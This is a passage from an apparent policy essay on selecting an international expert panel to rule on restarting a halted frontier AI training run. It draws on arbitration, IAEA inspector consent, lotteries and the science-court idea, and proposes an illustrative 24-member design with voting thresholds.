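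| Striking names from a list | Loses people with a known record | To whoever hires the regulars | Each side can block individuals | Weeks |
| Refusal of named people | Can lose the best specialists | Few, unless the state holds out for a friend | The inspected state | 30 days for each name |
| Random draw from a vetted pool | The pool's average | The pool's average | Whoever controls the pool | A day, once the pool exists |

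### Letting governments, officials or academies choose

Governments already elect one technical panel, the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf. It judges the data that coastal states submit when they want rights over the seabed more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Its 21 members must be experts in geology, geophysics or hydrography. Governments nominate the candidates, who need two-thirds of the votes to win a five-year term. Each region gets at least three seats.

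The commission has a sensible recusal rule. Seven members examine each claim, and they may not include the claimant's citizens or anyone who helped prepare its case, though those people can still take part when the full commission discusses the claim. But the government that nominates a member also pays that member's expenses, which makes it hard for the member to vote against its wishes. In 2017 an Eastern European seat stayed empty because nobody stood for it. Some states have waited more than ten years for an answer.

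An election doesn't test whether a candidate can do the work. Governments often promise to support each other's candidates, so a well-connected mediocre candidate can beat an excellent one from a country with few favours to trade. Governments also vote for candidates individually, so nobody is responsible for making sure the panel includes someone who can check a forecast.

One way to appoint the panel is to have an official draw up the whole list. For the UN's AI panel, the Secretary-General chose 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, or about 65 for each seat, and the General Assembly then voted on the list. This took five and a half months from the resolution that created the panel. Leaving out the states' vote doesn't necessarily save time. The European Commission appointed the EU panel's 60 members itself, but it opened applications in June 2025 and didn't make the appointments until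 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

An official who appoints the panel can be open to pressure from governments. A UN Secretary-General who wants a second term, for example, needs the Security Council's recommendation, which the United States and China can each veto. The official who appoints a restart panel should therefore serve a single term and publish the reasons for each appointment.

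Science academies have weaker ties to governments and developers. They can also act quickly. In March 2010, after critics found errors in a report by the UN's climate panel, the UN asked the InterAcademy Council, a body run by national academies, to review how the panel worked. A committee of twelve, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported by the end of August. Scientists also generally respect the academies' choices.

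Academies usually elect people late in their careers and for published work, and developers' engineers publish little. Some academies, including China's, also belong to the state. Academies would be better at choosing the people who run the selection than at choosing the panel.

When the US National Academies advise the federal government, a 1997 law lets them appoint someone with a relevant conflict of interest only if they disclose the conflict publicly and decide that it is unavoidable. A restart panel could use the same exception for a forecasting specialist, but "unavoidable" would need a strict definition, because nearly every developer would call its own former staff irreplaceable.

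### Striking names from a list

In arbitration, two sides in a dispute choose private judges, called arbitrators. ICSID's *Number of Arbitrators and Method of Appointment* explains how they can choose one when they don't agree. An official sends both sides the same list of at least three names. Each side has 15 days to delete the names it objects to and rank the rest. The official then appoints the best-ranked person neither side deleted. If no name remains, the official chooses.

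Letting each side delete names from a list is fast, and both sides find it hard to complain about the result. But it favours people without a known record. The developer would not support a safety researcher who had published doubts about forecasts, and the critics would not support an engineer who had defended the forecasts. If a side deletes every name, the official chooses instead. PCA's *UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules* explains that the official at the Permanent Court of Arbitration can then pick anyone.

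A restart also involves more than two parties. If the applicant could strike names, it would be helping to choose its own judges, so only governments should be able to strike them. The United States and China would each want some strikes, and so would the other states that have to enforce the halt.

Arbitration also shows that when the same few people get most of the work, they can end up judging some cases while acting as lawyers in similar ones. This practice, called double hatting, is common in disputes between foreign investors and states. Langford, Behn and Lie, in *The Ethics and Empirics of Double Hatting*, examined 1,077 cases up to the start of 2017. In 47% of them, at least one arbitrator was acting as a lawyer in another case at the same time. The 25 people who did this most held 412 appointments as arbitrators and acted as lawyers in 224 cases.

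An arbitrator who also works as a lawyer can write a ruling that helps a client in another case. Emmanuel Gaillard was an arbitrator in a dispute between Telekom Malaysia and Ghana while acting as a lawyer in another case, where he was challenging a ruling that Ghana relied on. A Dutch court told him to choose between the roles, and he gave up the other case. An AI evaluator would have a similar conflict if they judged one developer's safety case while helping another developer write its own.

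Defenders of double hatting say too few people are qualified. Langford and colleagues reject this because more than 600 people had served as arbitrators in at least one case. There may be no more people than that outside AI developers who could judge a restart, and far fewer who could assess a forecast, so the same defence would be more convincing for a restart panel than for arbitration.

Governments could not agree to ban double hatting, where someone works as an arbitrator in some cases and as a lawyer or expert witness in others, according to Ciarb (2023), a professional body for arbitrators. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2023) argued that a blanket ban would shrink the pool of arbitrators, because newcomers would have to give up their work as lawyers when they accepted a first appointment. As a compromise, UNCITRAL's *Code of Conduct for Arbitrators in International Investment Dispute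 Resolution* (2024) bars an arbitrator from also acting as a lawyer or expert witness in another case about the same government measure, the same or related parties, or the same treaty provision. After the arbitrator's case ends, the ban lasts three years for the same measure or parties and one year for the same provision.

The two sides can agree to waive these limits. A restart body should not allow that, because the people at risk from a bad decision would have no say in the waiver.

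### Refusing named people

Some international bodies let a government turn down individuals after their appointment. Under its model agreement for nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needs a state's consent to each inspector. The agency's head proposes a name, and the state has 30 days to answer, according to slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). If the state later withdraws its consent, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the head can take the matter to the agency's governing board.

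Letting a state reject inspectors gives it some protection against spies, and probably makes it more willing to accept inspections. But the state can also remove the inspectors who know most. Those whom Iran rejected in September 2023 had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", according to IAEA (2023). The agency accepted that its agreement with Iran formally permitted the move, and the team inspecting Iran already had no American or British members (Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023)). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* reports that the agency's board met in November and took no action.

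Even a few refusals can make a lenient judge much more likely. Suppose three in ten qualified people are lenient, and the applicant's government can tell which ones. Without refusals, it has a 30% chance of getting a lenient judge. With one refusal the chance is 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 51%, and with five it is 1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or 88%. A restart body should therefore limit the number of refusals and make governments use them before they know which file a person will judge.

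Rules about individuals don't help if a state stops cooperating altogether. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, Iran said it would not let inspectors see them (Naharnet, *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect*, 2026). In September 2026 it also rejected a return to routine inspections, according to state-run PressTV (*Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026).

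### Drawing lots

A lottery stops anyone from choosing a judge for a particular case. The World Trade Organization's appeal court had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. It chose the three by a partly random rotation, so governments could not predict who would hear their case. But every government had to consent to new members. From 2017 the United States blocked all appointments, and by December 2019 the court had too few members to hear new appeals. A restart body would need a rule that members stay in office until their successors take over.

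A random draw also makes a panel harder to pack. Suppose a developer has quietly won over eight of the 24 people in a pool, and nine people from the pool will judge a file. If the developer could pick the nine, it would have a majority. With a random draw, it would get a majority of at least five only about 9% of the time.

Choosing members by lot doesn't remove their ties, however. Between 2002 and 2006, Spain used a lottery to choose the committees that qualified academics for professorships. The economists Natalia Zinovyeva and Manuel Bagues found that candidates were about 50% more likely to succeed if the draw gave them a committee member with close ties to them, such as a former supervisor or co-author. A restart panel would still need recusal after the draw. It would also need a high standard for entry to the pool, because a draw is as likely to pick the weakest person in the pool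 as the strongest.

### The science court

Another approach is to give experts different jobs according to their ties. In 1967 the American engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what journalists later called a science court. He thought that members of scientific committees often arrived with their minds made up and answered to nobody. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, describes his three rules:

- The court decides only the scientific part of a dispute and leaves the moral and political parts to others.
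- Advocates argue for each side, and nobody who argues also judges.
- The court publishes its results.

In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination and a standing group of judges. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields who could follow the argument but had no stake in it. In a restart case, the applicant's engineers could argue that the run was safe, an opposing team could look for holes, and statisticians, security engineers and physicists could judge. The body could then recruit judges from a much larger group than the few hundred outsiders who know frontier AI.

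A task force under President Gerald Ford worked out the details of a science court in 1976. The judges' report would list the statements both sides accepted, the disputed statements the judges could settle, and those they could not. The report would not recommend a policy, according to *Science Court Experiment*. Field's *Science Courts* quotes the court's supporters, who admitted they had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth".

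About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, and 28 leaders of scientific organisations soon endorsed testing it. Jimmy Carter then became president, and the White House lost interest. In 1977 Minnesota's governor suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. In December of that year a protesters' newsletter supported the idea (Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*), but the two sides never agreed on how to hold the court. Kantrowitz said that the US energy department's predecessor had successfully used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors.

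The sociologist Allan Mazur, who served on the task force, ran part of a small trial. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls asking scientists on both sides of a New York power-line dispute to exchange lists of factual claims. The scientists had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. One side called the other's claims vague and untestable, but generally found the list much better after it was revised. Across this and other trials, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than expected.

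Nobody had the data to settle the disputes that remained. Mazur concluded that judges were unnecessary, since they would only say that nobody knew. A restart panel does need judges, because the run stays off until somebody decides. But a finding that nobody knows would still be useful, and under a halt it would mean that the run couldn't restart yet.

Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political argument always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed to take part. During a halt, the developers would be the losing side, so they would take part. Critics of AI might stay away for fear of making an approval look more respectable. The body would therefore have to pay a permanent team to argue the opposing case.

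Critics of the science court doubted that anyone could separate facts from values. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing the question is itself a political act. A panel considering a restart could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence depending on whether it was asked "Is there evidence that this model will be dangerous?" or "Is there evidence that it will be safe?" This is another reason for governments to choose the wording before anyone applies.

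Another critic of the science court, the lawyer Richard Talbott, pointed out that anyone who understands a technical dispute has probably taken a side. Kantrowitz proposed using judges from neighbouring fields to avoid this, but they may miss what a specialist would catch. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, objected that courtroom procedure is designed to be fair, not to find the truth. In experiments by Sevier (2014), people preferred a redesigned science court that combined argument between two sides with the court's own inquiry. A restart body could add a similar inquiry by having its technical staff run their own tests.

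Garfield (1989), in *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?*, worried that a science court would give unelected scientists great power over policy if people treated its findings as final, and would be one more advisory committee if people ignored them. A restart panel would have binding power from the start, so the first danger is the one that matters.

### Separating the evidence from the decision

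In a two-stage design, technical staff estimate the risk and a broader panel decides whether to accept it. The Redbook, a 1983 US report, recommended a similar division for federal regulators. It warned that a risk assessment can lose credibility if people think policy considerations affected it (Shrader-Frechette 1995). MIRI's draft treaty also divides the work between a technical body that proposes changes and governments that approve them.

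The broader panel would be much easier to fill because it could include economists, doctors and lawyers, but it would depend on a few staff for the facts. If the staff reported a risk of between 0.1% and 5%, the panel could justify almost any decision. It also might not notice if the staff all trusted the same faulty forecast. The residents' board in Cambridge coped with relying on others for the facts because it heard eminent biologists disagree.

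A political second stage can also deadlock. The European Food Safety Authority published its review of the weedkiller glyphosate in July 2023 and found no critical areas of concern. EU governments voted twice that autumn without reaching the required majority for or against renewing its approval, so the European Commission renewed it for ten years. If a run had been halted, a deadlock would keep it halted, so any group of states able to cause a deadlock could veto restarting it.

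Insiders can also testify without voting. English judges hearing ship collision cases often sit with experienced mariners, called nautical assessors. The assessors answer questions about seamanship, but the judge makes the decision and may reject their advice. Since 2004, lawyers for both sides have had the right to see the judge's questions and the assessors' answers and to comment on them.

A restart panel could use engineers from other developers in this way, and both the applicant and the opposing team could challenge what they said. In the earlier nine-member calculation, reliable witnesses raised the panel's accuracy from 90% to 97%. The arrangement fails if the voters don't know enough to ask good questions, so they need to be chosen as carefully as in any other design.

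### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration. Nobody has proposed or tested it, and most of the numbers are guesses.

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Size | 24 members: five Americans, five Chinese and 14 others, with at most two from any other country |
| Pool | An open call, plus nominations from governments and academies |
| Vetting | Seven scientists from outside AI, named by academies, set a test and mark it without seeing names; an ethics office excludes anyone with a job, contract or shares at a developer |
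| Strikes | The United States and China may each remove two names, and the other states may jointly remove two; reserve candidates of the same group fill the gaps |
| Judges for each file | One American, one Chinese and seven of the other 14, all drawn by lot |
| Terms | Six years, not renewable, with a third of members leaving every two years; members retake the test every two years |
| Recusal | Members declare all ties from the past five years, and nobody judges a company they worked for in the past two |
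| Later employment | No work for three years for a developer whose file the member judged, and none for one year for any other |

Governments would set the acceptable level of risk in advance. Technical staff would finish their tests before the hearing, where the applicant's engineers would face the opposing team. The nine judges would vote in writing on whether the risk was below the limit, and approval would need six votes.

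Requiring six votes to approve a run instead of five makes the panel approve fewer unsafe runs but refuse more safe ones. If each judge is right 70% of the time and judges independently, the panel approves 2.5% of unsafe runs instead of 10%, and refuses 27% of safe runs instead of 10%. If good testimony raises each judge's accuracy to 78%, a panel that requires six votes approves 0.5% of unsafe runs and refuses 11% of safe ones.

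Selection might take seven or eight months, so it would have to begin as soon as the halt did. There might also be too few candidates. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 100 candidates were neither American nor Chinese, which is just enough for 14 seats and six reserves if everyone agrees to serve. If half declined, the body could fill only ten of the 14 seats.

### Three critics of the design

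An American official would object that Americans have only one of the nine votes on an American company's future. Four votes are enough to stop a run. If Beijing had influence over four of the 14 members from other countries, the draw would seat at least three of them on 28% of files, where they and the Chinese judge could together block any American application. A Chinese official could make the same complaint about Washington.

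The official would also dislike showing a developer's secrets to people from as many as nine countries, and two strikes might not cover everyone whom American intelligence distrusted. The body could allow extra refusals on security grounds if a government showed its evidence to the ethics office, and it could let judges read files only on its own premises. But the official would really want a veto. Either country can already walk out, but doing so is politically damaging, while a formal veto would let it block a rival's run with almost no political consequences.

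A diplomat from a developing country would worry that all 14 of the other seats could go to Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Japan and South Korea, where more people have had the computing power to practise for the entry test. More than 100 governments would also share two strikes, the same number Washington gets alone. The worry seems realistic, because the University of Oslo reports that the small group at the centre of arbitration consists almost entirely of Western men.

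Reserving seven of the 14 seats for citizens of developing countries other than China, with at least four of the seven working in such a country, would address much of this. Those states could also have two strikes of their own. But if only three of their candidates passed the test in the first year, the body would have to leave four seats empty or lower the standard. Leaving the seats empty would be safer, as long as the body trained people to fill them and kept them reserved until then.

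A sceptical safety researcher would worry more that the panel will approve a dangerous training run. The test favours people who predict past runs well, and none of those runs ended in catastrophe. It might therefore select 24 people who share the same misplaced confidence in forecasts, and a six-vote rule would not help if all nine judges made the same mistake. Strikes could make this worse, because the US and China might both use theirs to remove the most outspoken pessimists. Part of the test should use invented files with hidden dangers, including some in which the forecast looks excellent.

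A refused developer could apply again and get nine new judges. If each hearing independently had a 2.5% chance of approving an unsafe run, a developer that applied ten times would have a 22% chance of getting it approved at least once. The same nine judges should therefore hear any repeat application, and only after the technical staff confirm that the developer has supplied the missing evidence or changed the run.
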